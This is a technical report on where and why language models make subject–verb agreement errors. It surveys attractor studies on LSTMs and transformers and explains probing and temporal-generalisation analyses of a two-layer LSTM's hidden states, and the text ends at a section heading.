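# Where and When Language Models Lose Grammatical Number: Tracing Agreement Errors Through Hidden States

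## How a model can get subject–verb agreement wrong

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It learns grammar only from the text it is trained to predict, and subject–verb agreement has become a standard test of how much it learns. In English, a present-tense verb agrees with its subject in number, as in "the key is on the table" and "the keys are on the table". This holds even when another noun comes between them. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb agrees with "keys", not with the nearer noun "cabinet". A model makes an agreement error when it gives the wrong form, here "is", a higher probability than the right one.

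*Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016) started the work that applies this test to neural networks. The test is informative when the easiest shortcut, agreeing with the most recent noun, gives the wrong answer. A noun between the subject and the verb is called an attractor if its number is opposite to the subject's, so "cabinet" is an attractor after "keys", but "cabinets" would not be. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues, 2020) describes how attractors affect people too. In experiments that go back to Bock and Miller in 1991, speakers completing a fragment such as "The keys to the cabinet" choose the wrong verb more often when the two nouns differ in number.

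A wrong verb form alone does not show what failed or at which word, so finding out requires looking inside the network. *Under the Hood* (Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues, 2018) does this for an LSTM, an older type of network that processes a sentence one word at a time. Most research on the inner workings of models has studied how they get agreement right, which shows where an error could arise but not where any particular error did.

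### Scoring an agreement error

The experimenter gives the model a sentence up to the verb and compares the probabilities of two forms of the same verb, ignoring everything else the model might have predicted. The agreement margin is the difference of their logarithms:

$$m = \log p(\text{correct form}) - \log p(\text{incorrect form})$$

A negative margin is an agreement error. In an invented example, a model assigns "are" a probability of 0.03 and "is" a probability of 0.05 after "The keys to the cabinet". Using natural logarithms, the margin is ln 0.03 − ln 0.05 = −0.51. After "The key to the cabinet", the same model assigns "is" 0.10 and "are" 0.01, for a margin of +2.30. The two fragments are a minimal pair because they differ only in the number of the subject.

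The plural subject "keys" did affect the model's choice of verb, even though the model still favoured "is". The log odds of "are" against "is" were −0.51 with "keys" as the subject and −2.30 with "key", so the plural raised them by 1.79. But both sentences share a lean towards "is", measured by the midpoint of the two values, −1.41. The plural subject raises the log odds only 0.90 above that midpoint, which is too little to favour "are". The lean may come from "cabinet" or from a general preference for "is" unrelated to this sentence. Running the pair again with "cabinets" would help distinguish the two explanations.

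Models do have general preferences of this sort, and these can favour the plural. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) point out in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* that the plural form of an English verb is usually more frequent than the singular because it is identical to the infinitive ("greet" against "greets"), so a network falling back on word frequency would tend towards plural verbs.

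Most studies report accuracy, the share of sentences with a positive margin. Accuracy ignores the size of the margin, so some studies also report a graded score. The "success probability" of Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues is the correct form's share of the two forms' combined probability, which is 0.03/(0.03 + 0.05) = 0.375 in the invented error. It equals $1/(1+e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the margin. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, count a minimal pair as correct only if the model gets both sentences right. Early in training, their models favoured the singular verb whatever the subject was, which would have scored about 50% by sentence but scored less than 2% by pair.

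An attractor can also reduce the margin without making it negative. Psycholinguists call any such influence agreement attraction, and they often measure it in surprisal, the negative base-2 logarithm of a word's probability. The surprisal of the wrong form minus that of the right form is the agreement margin in bits. Von der Malsburg and Padó (2026) tested eleven transformers in *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing*. After fragments like "The slogan on the poster", the surprisal of "were" was on average 7.2 bits higher than that of "was", a factor of roughly 150 in probability. Making the second noun plural ("posters") reduced the difference by 2.3 bits to about 4.9, which still favoured the correct verb by a factor of 30. Attraction is evidence of an error only when the margin falls below zero, and although these models clearly showed attraction, their average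 margin stayed well above that.

### What the networks hold between subject and verb

An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads left to right and carries a summary of the sentence from one word, or time step, to the next. Giulianelli and colleagues and Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues examined the same one, a model that Gulordava and colleagues had trained on Wikipedia text in 2018. It has two layers of 650 units, stacked so that the output of the first is the input of the second. Each layer keeps two vectors: a memory cell $C_t$, which is the long-term store, and a hidden activation $h_t$, which is what the layer passes on. At each word it updates them as follows, unit by unit:

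$$C_t = f_t \circ C_{t-1} + i_t \circ \tilde{C}_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \circ \tanh(C_t)$$

Here $\tilde{C}_t$ is the candidate new content at the current word, between −1 and 1, and the three gates are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network recomputes at every word. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old cell is kept. The input gate $i_t$ sets how much new content is added. The output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the cell passes into the hidden activation. The network predicts the next word using only the second layer's hidden activation.

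A unit might code plural as positive and singular as negative. Again with invented values, "keys" sets its cell to 0.80, and at "cabinet" the new content is −0.70. If the forget gate is 1 and the input gate is 0, the cell stays at 0.80 and the unit still codes plural. If the gates are 0.3 and 0.9, the cell becomes 0.3 × 0.80 − 0.9 × 0.70 = −0.39. The unit now codes singular and holds no record of the earlier plural.

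Transformers keep much more. In the account of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, every position in the text has its own vector, the residual stream, which starts as a representation of the word itself and then passes up through the layers. Each layer adds to it twice. First come the attention heads, which bring in information from other positions; then comes the MLP, a feed-forward network that transforms each position's vector separately. For position $i$, a head in layer $l$ adds

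$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}\, x_j^{\,l-1} W_{OV}$$

where $x_j^{\,l-1}$ is the residual stream at position $j$ as the previous layer left it, the matrix $W_{OV}$ determines what the head copies, and the attention weights $a_{i,j}$ determine where it copies from. The weights are positive and sum to one. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, stress that "where from" and "what" are separable, so a head could look at the right noun and still copy something other than its number. They add that information, once in the stream, stays there unless a later component removes it.

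Because everything in the residual stream is a sum, so is the log-odds scale from the invented example. The model turns the final vector $x_n$ at the last position into one score per word, and in the difference between two log probabilities the normalising term cancels:

$$\log p(\text{are}) - \log p(\text{is}) = x_n \cdot (u_{\text{are}} - u_{\text{is}})$$

with $u$ standing for the output weights of each word. Setting aside a rescaling step, one can split $x_n$ into the contributions of every head, every MLP and the starting vector, and see how far each one pushes towards "are" or "is". One detail matters for attractors. The model predicts the verb from the last position before it, and in "The keys to the cabinet" that position belongs to "cabinet". The attractor's number is there from the start. The subject's has to travel.

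In this report, "hidden state" means a network's vector at a given word and layer. This is the memory cell or hidden activation in an LSTM, and the residual stream in a transformer.

### Four points of failure

Yao and colleagues break agreement into three steps. The model has to recognise and store the subject's number, carry it to the position where it predicts the verb, and use it to make the matching verb form more probable. An error can start at any of these steps.

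The number may be mis-stored, so that the state at "keys" encodes a singular, or only a weak plural, before "cabinet" has appeared. It may be lost, meaning that it is stored correctly at the subject but is gone by the time the model needs it. It may be outweighed, meaning that it reaches the verb and favours "are", but the attractor "cabinet" favours "is" more strongly. Or it may be unused, meaning that it is detectable in the network's states but the choice of verb depends on something else, such as word frequency.

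To tell these failures apart, researchers read grammatical number from the hidden states, usually by training a small classifier called a probe (or diagnostic classifier). They also change a hidden state and measure how the margin changes. Each failure should produce a different set of findings.

| Failure | State at the subject | State just before the verb | Intervention that tells |
|---|---|---|---|
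| Mis-stored | Number wrong, or weaker than in sentences the model gets right | Wrong or weak | Correcting the state at the subject repairs the verb |
| Lost | Number right and as strong as usual | Subject's number missing | Putting the number back after the point of loss repairs the verb |
| Outweighed | Right | Subject's number present, attractor's too | Removing the attractor's contribution repairs the verb, with nothing added for the subject |
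| Unused | Right | Right, and a probe finds it | Erasing the number leaves the margin where it was |

Real evidence is less clear-cut than the table. Correcting the verb by intervening at the subject does not prove that the subject's number was stored wrongly. In the invented example, the plural subject contributed 0.90 against a lean of 1.41. Strengthening the plural signal at "keys" until it contributed 1.50 would correct the verb even if the original signal was normal and the attractor caused the error. This is why the first row requires the state to be worse than in sentences the model handles correctly. Both problems are also likely to occur together in some sentences, because a weakly stored number is easier to outweigh.

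A probe may fail to find number because the network has re-encoded it in a form the probe never learned. It may also find number that the model doesn't use. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes a functional encoding, which the model uses in its predictions, from a spurious one, which only the probe uses. The paper argues that a probe must be able to extract the number for the model to use it, but that extraction alone does not show use. In its experiments on BERT, a transformer that fills in a missing word, a linear probe removes nearly all uncertainty about a noun's number at every layer, so the probe's result cannot identify the layer that matters. Only the last column of the table can distinguish a number that was outweighed from one that was not used.

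The outweighed case has a parallel outside grammar. *Failure by Interference* (2025) traces language models' errors in balancing parentheses to faulty mechanisms that overshadow sound ones in the same model. Whether agreement errors work this way has to be tested separately, but given this finding, we can't safely infer from a wrong answer that the model lacked the right information.

### What overwriting means in each architecture

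An LSTM can lose the subject's number when it processes a later word. In "the keys to the cabinet", information about "keys" reaches the verb only through the states at "to", "the" and "cabinet", each of which replaces the one before. If the gates at "cabinet" replace the plural with the singular in every unit that held it, the network has no earlier copy from which to recover the plural.

In a left-to-right transformer, an attractor that follows the subject cannot change the hidden states at the subject's position. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this as the standard architecture behind OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude models. Its attention heads take information only from the current position and earlier ones, so the states at "keys" are identical in every layer whether the text continues with "to the cabinet", "to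 the cabinets" or nothing. If number is weakly represented at "keys", the cause is the word itself, the text before it, or higher layers removing what lower layers wrote at that position. Any interference from "cabinet" must occur as information moves to the prediction position or at that position itself.

The subject's number can be both "lost" and "outweighed" in a single step on the way to the verb. A head's attention weights sum to one, so putting more weight on "cabinet" leaves less for "keys", and the head then delivers less of the subject's number and more of the attractor's. *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference* (2023) treats attention as retrieval from memory in which similar nouns interfere with each other, and *Quantifying the cross-linguistic effects of syncretism on agreement attraction* (2026) measures the attention from the verb's position to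 the true subject and to the attractor. Such weights are suggestive at best because, as Ferrando and colleagues note, they leave out the size of the vectors being weighted. A small weight on a large vector may count for more than a large weight on a small one. Splitting the margin into contributions, as above, comes closer to measuring the head's effect on the verb.

BERT is bidirectional, so it belongs to neither group. Each position takes in information from the words on both sides. To test agreement, the experimenter hides the verb and compares the two forms at the gap, with the rest of the sentence in view. Von der Malsburg and Padó left BERT out of a comparison with people reading word by word because those readers cannot see what comes after the verb. In BERT, "cabinet" can alter the state at "keys" in any layer after the word's starting vector, so an attractor could corrupt the number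 information at the subject itself. A probe result at the subject therefore needs to specify the layer, because "keys" could be clearly plural in lower layers and less clearly plural in higher ones. Lasri and colleagues found that most of the number information passing from noun to verb in BERT goes indirectly, through other words in the sentence. An attractor can affect those words too, so they are also worth checking.

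## What the pattern of errors shows

Behavioural tests examine agreement errors directly, using nothing but the model's output.

### More attractors, more errors

Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg fed LSTMs present-tense sentences from Wikipedia word by word, some of them with attractors. According to *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), a survey of what neural networks learn about syntax, a network trained only to predict the next word chose the wrong form in 6.78% of the sentences. Its error rate rose steeply with the number of attractors, and with four it did much worse than chance. For networks trained with an explicit grammatical target, such as the number of the verb, the error rate rose to only 17.6% with four attractors. In *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, Lappin (2026) reports that he and Bernardy found a similar decline in accuracy in 2017, using more intervening nouns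 and other kinds of recurrent network.

A score below chance means that something was steadily favouring the wrong form. If the network had only lost the subject's number, its choices would have been unrelated to the right answer. The attractors are the obvious candidate, although a fixed preference for one form could have the same effect if most of the hardest sentences called for the other. An LSTM has enough memory for the task, since the directly trained networks usually chose the right form even with four attractors. The network trained on next-word prediction had not learned to do this reliably.

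A model can also pick the right verb without using grammatical number, because some nouns and verbs often occur together. Gulordava and colleagues controlled for this in 2018 by replacing every content word in a set of real sentences with a random word of the same grammatical form, which produced nonsense like Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". In English, their LSTM chose the right verb in 81.0% of the original sentences and 74.1% of the nonsense ones, so it kept most of its accuracy without help from meaning. But the seven-point drop suggests that in some ordinary sentences, familiar word combinations make up for a number signal that is too weak on its own.

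Transformers soon surpassed these scores. BERT was nearly perfect on the Wikipedia sentences, and extra attractors did not noticeably affect its accuracy. It also beat the recurrent networks on the nonsense sentences. But BERT's input also includes the words after the verb, so its task was easier.

### Eleven transformers, two constructions

Von der Malsburg and Padó tested left-to-right transformers of 124 million to 4 billion parameters, from the GPT, Bloom, XGLM and Gemma-3 families. They took their sentences from a 2009 reading study by Wagers, Lau and Phillips, so they could compare the models with people in each condition. Every item has eight versions, which vary whether the subject is singular or plural, whether a second noun is singular or plural, and whether the verb agrees with the subject. In the first experiment, the second noun is in a prepositional phrase ("The slogan on the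 posters unsurprisingly was/were designed"). In the second, the subject is in an object relative clause and the other noun comes before the clause ("The marines who the officer wants/want to promote").

Readers in the 2009 study showed attraction only when the subject was singular, the other noun was plural and the verb was wrongly plural. They read "were" faster after "the slogan on the posters" than after "the slogan on the poster", and the same happened with relative clauses.

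For the models, the regression estimates imply the following average agreement margins, in bits:

| Subject | Other noun | Prepositional phrase | Object relative clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | Singular | 7.22 | 3.67 |
| Singular | Plural | 4.96 | 2.64 |
| Plural | Plural | 5.61 | 7.28 |
| Plural | Singular | 5.26 | 7.55 |

In the prepositional sentences, all eleven models showed the effect seen in humans. Making "poster" plural lowered the surprisal of "were" by 2.4 bits, making it about five times as probable, and left the surprisal of "was" almost unchanged. A singular "poster" after "slogans" had a much weaker effect, reducing the margin by only 0.35 bits. This reverse effect on the wrong verb was significant in nine of the models but not in the 2009 readers, although two studies of human speech production have found such an effect. The surprisal of wrong verbs rose by about 1.4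 bits for every tenfold increase in parameters, but attraction did not reliably shrink with model size.

The pattern did not hold in relative clauses. Most models still showed attraction when the subject was singular and the verb was wrong, but the XGLM models did not, and the model families differed on much of the rest. The strangest result came from correct sentences with plural subjects, such as "The marine who the officers want to promote". The singular "marine" should make "want" less probable, if it has any effect, but in ten of the eleven models it made "want" more probable. No model fully reproduced the human pattern.

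Some of the differences in the table have little to do with attraction. In the relative clauses, the midpoint between the two conditions with matching nouns lies 1.8 bits towards the plural verb. The verbs in these clauses are ordinary ones such as "want", whose plural form is also the infinitive. In the prepositional sentences, where the choice is between "was" and "were", the midpoint lies 0.8 bits towards the singular. The models come closest to error, on average, when a relative clause has a singular subject and the other noun is plural. The plural noun reduces the margin by about one bit, and the general preference for plural verbs reduces it by more.

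Because the two experiments use different verbs, the breakdown could come from the construction or from the verbs, which were harder for the models to predict in the second experiment. Von der Malsburg and Padó point out that if the verbs were the cause, larger models should look more human, but the Gemma-3 models, which include the largest in the study, looked least human. The paper also raises the possibility that models learn attraction errors from their training text, since people make them in writing. If so, a model may raise the probability of "were" after "the slogan on the posters" because writers sometimes put it there, without having lost the subject's number at any point.

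Word order also matters, because "posters" comes after "slogan" and cannot alter the hidden states there, while "marines" comes before "officer" and can affect how the model stores the number of "officer". The relative clauses therefore allow interference with storage that the prepositional phrases rule out, but surprisal at the verb is not enough to tell whether it happened.

### How close the attractor is to the verb

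*Assessing the influence of attractor-verb distance on grammatical agreement* (Zacharopoulos, Desbordes and Sablé-Meyer, 2023) kept sentence length constant and moved the attractor. The attractor, "journalists", is right before the verb in "The writer who knows the happy young journalists climbs" and two words earlier in "The writer who knows the journalists the most climbs". The study compared 34 people with two transformers: GPT-Neo, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters, and a version of T5 trained to correct grammar.

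Both models performed close to chance when the attractor stood next to the verb, while people mostly overcame the interference. An attractor reduced GPT-Neo's accuracy only when it was near the verb. With a mismatching attractor, people made about as many errors at either distance. Zacharopoulos and colleagues suggest that the models relied on how likely words are to appear next to each other. For example, "journalists climb" is a likely sequence even when the subject is "writer".

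The test was small, with five sentences for each combination of conditions. Neighbouring words also cannot fully explain the errors. In "The marines who the officer want", the noun next to the verb is its subject, "officer", but most of von der Malsburg and Padó's models still showed attraction to "marines".

### One error, two causes

Michaelov and Arnett (2025), in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, tracked agreement accuracy during training. They used Pythia models of 14 million to 410 million parameters, from a collection that includes ten training runs of each size and copies saved at many points during training. They plotted accuracy separately for each combination of subject and attractor instead of averaging over all sentences.

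When choosing between "is" and "are", the models at first favoured "is", the more frequent word, almost regardless of the subject. Somewhere between training steps 128 and 512, they became sensitive to the noun just before the verb. Accuracy rose sharply for plural subjects that had no attractor or were followed by another plural noun. It fell for singular subjects with a plural attractor, which the models had been getting right only because they favoured "is". After that, accuracy improved in all conditions.

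In both early phases, the models did badly on plural subjects with a singular attractor, as in "the keys to the cabinet". They favoured "is" at first because it is frequent and later because "cabinet" is singular. Accuracy in this condition hardly changed between the two phases, so the change in cause is visible only in the other conditions.

Most other verbs started with the opposite preference, for "admire" over "admires", because their plural form is more common. The phases came later for verbs whose singular form the model splits into two tokens. This fits the paper's suggestion that the models first learn how common each word is, then which words tend to follow which, then longer sequences. Michaelov and Arnett call their analysis exploratory and leave open whether the models track literal word sequences or something more general.

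### Nested clauses and a fair comparison with people

A model sometimes has to keep track of the number of two subjects at once. In "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red", it needs the number of "man" for "holds" and then the number of "keys" for "are". Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues tested an Italian LSTM on such sentences and expected it to struggle, because few of its units carry number over long distances. The network made almost no errors when one agreement finished before the next began. When one agreement was inside the other and the inner clause contained a phrase like "near the cabinet", it usually gave the inner verb the number of the outer subject if the two subjects differed in number. It got the outer verb right more often than not, even though that verb was further from its subject.

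Sixty-one Italian-speaking students then looked for agreement violations in sentences of the same types. They too missed more violations on the inner verb than on the outer one, but they stayed marginally above chance (p = 0.028).

*Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, 2021) repeated the test in English with four sizes of GPT-2. On short inner clauses ("the keys that the man holds"), the models made almost no errors on the inner verb. Adding three words to the clause, such as "near the cabinet", made them perform worse than chance on that verb. Lakretz and colleagues interpret this as a failure of recursion, the ability to process one structure inside another of the same kind.

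The result is narrower than the title suggests. The transformers fell below chance only when a singular inner subject came between a plural outer subject and a plural attractor, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds". The LSTM also failed on the reverse combination, a plural inner subject between two singular nouns. All the models made more errors on singular subjects than on plural ones, which suggests a general preference for plural verbs. This preference would add to the influence of the two plural nouns in favouring the incorrect "hold" in the first combination, but would favour the correct verb in the reverse. It may therefore explain part of what looks like a failure of recursion.

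Lampinen objected that the models and people had been tested under unequal conditions. The students had 40 practice trials at the start of each session and feedback after every answer, while the models got only the test sentence. He gave Chinchilla, a 2022 language model, a few example sentences before each test item. According to Lappin, two examples were enough for the 7-billion-parameter version to match people, and to surpass them on the more complex sentences. The 70-billion-parameter version outperformed people on almost all the structures. Eight examples improved both versions. Lampinen also reanalysed the human data and, according to *Language Models as Models of Language*, found that people performed near chance the first few times they saw the hardest structures.

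The reply makes it hard to argue that transformers as a class cannot process such sentences. It does not overturn the GPT-2 result, because Chinchilla is much larger and was given examples, and either difference could explain its success. Michaelov and Arnett, however, interpret the same study as evidence that even large models often fail at difficult grammatical tasks.

The model makes fewer agreement errors with eight examples than with two, even though the extra examples do not change its weights. This shows that the model already had the means to get some of the missed verbs right. It is unclear where the examples take effect, because they come before the test sentence and can change the hidden states at every word in it.

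### How often larger models still fail

Agreement errors have become rare in ordinary text. *Language Models as Models of Language* observes that GPT-3 and GPT-4 hardly ever make grammatical mistakes. But when tested without examples, GPT-3 did no better than chance on the nested sentences that GPT-2 had failed on. Lappin (2026) concludes that large models outperform people on agreement, but his main evidence is Chinchilla. The newer experiments use small models, with at most 4 billion parameters in von der Malsburg and Padó and 410 million in Michaelov and Arnett. None of these works gives a failure rate for the largest models of 2025 and 2026.

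Asking a chatbot whether a sentence is correct would not fill the gap, because answering a question about grammar takes more than choosing the right verb. The answers can therefore make a model seem worse at agreement than it is. In 2023, Dentella and colleagues asked three variants of GPT-3 for such judgments and found low accuracy and unstable answers. Hu and colleagues then compared probabilities for minimal pairs built on the same sentences, and language models scored at or near the maximum on most constructions.

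Studdiford and Misra (2026), in *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*, tested the 2-billion and 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, a recent model that also accepts images. They taught each version a pair of invented nouns, one singular and one plural. In one condition, the captions were identical and only the pictures, of one creature or several, indicated a noun's number. In the other, sentences such as "The [wug] runs" indicated it. They then tested agreement with zero to three attractors, using 700 sentence pairs for each number of attractors. Accuracy on the invented nouns fell with more attractors but stayed above chance, and accuracy was higher for real nouns.

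Studdiford and Misra's design comes unusually close to locating a source of error from behaviour alone. They froze the whole model except for the vectors of the new nouns, and the test sentences for new and real nouns differed only in the subject. The extra errors must therefore originate in the vector that enters the network at the subject. That vector may encode number poorly, or it may lack something else that real nouns have. The experimenters know where the difference begins only because they introduced it there, so behaviour alone can't establish where an ordinary agreement error begins.

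### Storage or retrieval

Psycholinguists disagree about when attraction happens in people. One view is that the subject's number is corrupted in storage, before the verb. Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues describe a family of such theories, in which the number of "cabinets" moves up the syntactic tree of "the key to the cabinets" and interferes with the number of the whole phrase. These theories predict less interference the deeper the attractor lies in the tree, which fits the finding that people make more errors after an attractor in a prepositional phrase than after one in a relative clause. They don't explain errors as well when the interfering noun is higher in the tree than the subject, as "marines" is in "The marines who the officer want", because number would then have to move downwards.

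On the other view, the stored number is intact and the error occurs during retrieval. The verb triggers a memory search for a noun with matching features, and "were" sometimes retrieves "cabinets" because both are plural. In the version Wagers and colleagues favour, the search starts only when the verb violates the reader's expectation. That would explain why people show attraction with wrong verbs and little or none with correct ones. Zacharopoulos and colleagues consider neither theory complete, since neither always clearly explains how people process grammatical sentences.

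The retrieval theory does not transfer directly to language models. As Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues note, a model's error arises when it predicts the next word, before a verb has appeared that could start a search. We can still ask whether the subject's stored number is damaged. In an LSTM, a storage fault would mean that the states carrying "plural" change as the network reads "to the cabinet". In a left-to-right transformer, later words cannot change the states at "keys", so the damage would have to be in a later state that represents the whole phrase. A retrieval fault would leave the number at "keys" intact, but the attention heads at the last word would bring in too little of it, or too much of the attractor's number.

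The models' outputs do not decide between the two. In people, attraction that appears with wrong verbs and not with right ones counts as evidence for retrieval, and the transformers showed the same asymmetry after prepositional phrases. In a model, though, it can follow from arithmetic. The average surprisals in von der Malsburg and Padó's data correspond to a probability of about 0.022 for "was" after "the slogan on the poster" and 0.00015 for "were". A plural "posters" raises the second figure to about 0.00076. Even if the whole increase came at the expense of "was", the surprisal of "was" would rise by only

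$$-\log_2\!\left(1 - \frac{0.0006}{0.022}\right) \approx 0.04 \text{ bits},$$

which is too little for the experiment to detect. Any mechanism that shifts a little probability from "was" to "were" will produce the asymmetry, whether the fault lies in storage or in retrieval.

### Why error rates do not identify a layer or a time step

Changing the subject from "key" to "keys" measures the total effect of the subject's number on the margin, but not where any of that effect was lost. In the previous section's invented example, the plural subject would contribute 0.90 whether the plural was weakly represented at "keys", had faded by "cabinet", or reached the final layer but had little influence there.

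Michaelov and Arnett also tested their grammatical subjects without the prepositional phrase, which narrows the possible explanations a little. If a model gets the verb right after "The keys" but wrong after "The keys to the cabinet", the number was available at "keys" in a usable form. It could still have been weaker than usual there, strong enough for a verb that follows immediately but not for one that follows an attractor. Replacing "cabinet" with "cabinets" also doesn't show whether the attractor erased the subject's number or merely outweighed it.

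Errors are even harder to trace to a particular layer, because every prediction passes through all the layers and no change of wording can bypass just one.

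## Reading grammatical number from an LSTM word by word

To find where agreement errors begin, Giulianelli and colleagues recorded the internal states of Gulordava's two-layer LSTM at every word, then compared the sentences where it got the verb right with those where it got the verb wrong. On the Gulordava test set, the model chose the right verb in 78.1% of the ordinary sentences and 70.7% of the nonsense ones, about three points below the published scores. The researchers could not explain the gap, but Gulordava's public script gave the same lower scores when they ran it.

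### Ten classifiers

The method, diagnostic classification, has three steps. The experimenter runs the network on a set of sentences and saves its vectors at every word, then labels each vector with the number of the sentence's main verb, and finally trains a small classifier to predict the label from the vector. With a linear classifier, the estimated probability that the verb is plural is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

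where $h$ is the network's vector, $w$ holds one weight for each of its 650 units, and $b$ is a constant. The classifier adds up evidence from all the units and answers "plural" if the total is above zero. If it does well on new sentences, something in the vector goes along with number.

Giulianelli and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each of ten LSTM components: the hidden activation, the memory cell and the three gates, in both layers. The training data were 1,000 Wikipedia sentences, all with five words between subject and verb. Each classifier used a single set of weights for every word of the sentence. They tested the classifiers on two sets of sentences, one that the LSTM got right and one that it got wrong. They aimed for 100 sentences in each, but errors were sometimes scarce, and some sets had as few as 50.

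The average accuracies were as follows, where guessing would give 0.50:

| Component | Lower layer, verb right | Lower layer, verb wrong | Upper layer, verb right | Upper layer, verb wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden activation | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Memory cell | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Forget gate | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Input gate | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Output gate | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.87 | 0.60 |

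Number was easiest to read from the upper layer's memory cell, where accuracy was 0.91 when the LSTM got the verb right and 0.65 when it got the verb wrong. Accuracy was lower for the errors in all ten components, by 12 to 18 points in the lower layer and 25 to 28 in the upper layer, which predicts the next word.

These averages over several word positions hide large changes within the sentence. In both sets, accuracy peaked at or just after the subject and again at the verb. The second peak is irrelevant to the error because by then the network has made its prediction and read the correct verb. Between the peaks, accuracy for sentences the network got right and those it got wrong diverged at the attractor when it stood three words after the subject, but not at the same position in sentences without an attractor.

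The paper is unclear about whether the training sentences contained attractors. It describes the set as unrestricted but gives it the label used for sentences without attractors. If there were none, a classifier could have scored well by reading the number of the most recent noun. It would then fail at an attractor even if the hidden state still encoded the subject's number. This alone would not explain why it failed more often in the sentences with the wrong verb.

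### Training at one word and testing at another

Number was harder to read between the subject and the verb than at either of them, yet the network usually chose the right verb. Giulianelli and colleagues suspected that the network kept the number in a different form between them. To test this, they used temporal generalisation, a method from brain research that King and Dehaene (2014) describe in *Characterizing the dynamics of mental representations*. The experimenter trains one classifier for each time step, using only the states at that step, and tests it at all the others. The results form a matrix with training time on one axis and test time on the other.

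If the LSTM encodes number the same way over several steps, a classifier trained at one of those steps also works at the others, and the matrix contains a square of high scores. If the information persists but its form keeps changing, each classifier works only near the step it was trained on, and the high scores lie along the diagonal. Testing each classifier only at the step it was trained on would give the same result in both cases.

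In the test sentences, the subject is at step 0, the attractor at step 3 and the verb at step 6, as in "The **keys** to the **cabinet** over there **are**". For sentences that the LSTM got right, the upper layer's memory cell had at least two codes for number. Classifiers trained at the subject or the verb did poorly at other steps. Those trained at steps 1 to 5 worked at each of those steps, and the one trained at step 4 had the highest accuracy across the sentence. Giulianelli and colleagues call the code at the subject "surface" and the longer-lasting one "deep".

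A classifier trained only at "keys" would therefore fail to detect number one word later, even in sentences where the LSTM predicts the right verb. Researchers can infer that the LSTM has lost number only if their classifier is known to read the encoding used at later words.

A similar test at step 4 trained classifiers on one component and applied them to another. The upper layer's hidden activation and memory cell represented number in similar ways. This is unsurprising, because neither the tanh function nor the output gate can change a unit's sign, so each unit has the same sign in both.

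The matrix for sentences with the wrong verb differed in two places. Accuracy was already lower at steps 0 and 1, before any attractor appeared. It then dropped below 50% at steps 4 and 5, just after the attractor, while sentences with the right verb showed only a slight dip at the attractor. Giulianelli and colleagues conclude from the early difference that an important part of the problem is how the network encodes number when the subject appears, which is mis-storing in the terms used earlier.

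The attractor appears after step 0, so the difference at that step must come from the subjects or the words before them. After some nouns or openings, the memory cell encodes number less clearly, and the network makes more agreement errors. This fits Studdiford and Misra's finding that agreement was worse for invented nouns than for real ones in otherwise identical sentences.

### What a score below 50% means

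Giulianelli and colleagues' scores suggest that in the error sentences, the network's states contain information about number after the attractor, although they write that the states contain none. Without that information, a classifier would score about 50% on a balanced set of singular and plural sentences. Their classifier scores well below that, so it is systematically wrong, which is only possible if the states contain information about number.

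This result is familiar in brain research. In *Two Distinct Dynamic Modes Subtend the Detection of Unexpected Sounds*, King, Gramfort and colleagues (2014) trained a classifier to tell expected sounds from unexpected ones using brain activity 114 milliseconds after the sound. It scored 70.7% at 114 milliseconds but 34.3% at 200 milliseconds, where it took most expected sounds for unexpected ones and vice versa because the pattern of activity had partly reversed. (These scores are areas under the curve, explained below, for which chance is also 50%.) They add that a classifier should not, in principle, score significantly below 50% at the time step it was trained on. The classifier in the LSTM study could, because its training sentences were not sorted by outcome and its test sentences were all errors.

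A study of human mistakes used nearly the same design. In Robinson, Rich and Woolgar's *Linking the Brain with Behavior* (2022), 22 people saw a square in one of four positions, some of them easy to confuse, and pressed a button according to one of two rules. Classifiers were trained on brain activity from correct trials and tested on trials with mistakes. When people had confused the position, their brain activity at first matched the true position. From about 355 milliseconds before the response, it matched the wrong one, and classifier accuracy fell below chance. When people had used the wrong rule, the true position stayed readable.

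By the same reasoning, the LSTM's memory cell after "The keys to the cabinet" looks like that of a sentence with a singular subject, probably because of the attractor, "cabinet". But the cell may still hold the plural, because a linear classifier gives only the total of the units' contributions. Suppose the units that still hold the plural of "keys" contribute +0.8 and those that hold the singular of "cabinet" contribute −1.3. The total is −0.5, so the classifier outputs "singular" even though the plural is still there. A lost plural can give the same score, so telling the two cases apart requires looking at individual units.

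An unbalanced error set could also produce a low score. King and Dehaene warn that plain accuracy can mislead when a classifier puts nearly everything in one class. If 70 of 100 error sentences had singular subjects and the classifier labelled them all plural, it would score 30% without detecting number at all. They prefer the area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen plural sentence gets a higher plural score than a randomly chosen singular one. It would be 50% in this example and below 50% in a true reversal. Giulianelli and colleagues report plain accuracy and do not say how many of the error sentences were singular. The timing favours a reversal, because a constant bias towards one answer should have pushed accuracy below 50% before the attractor as well.

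### Few errors, sorted by outcome

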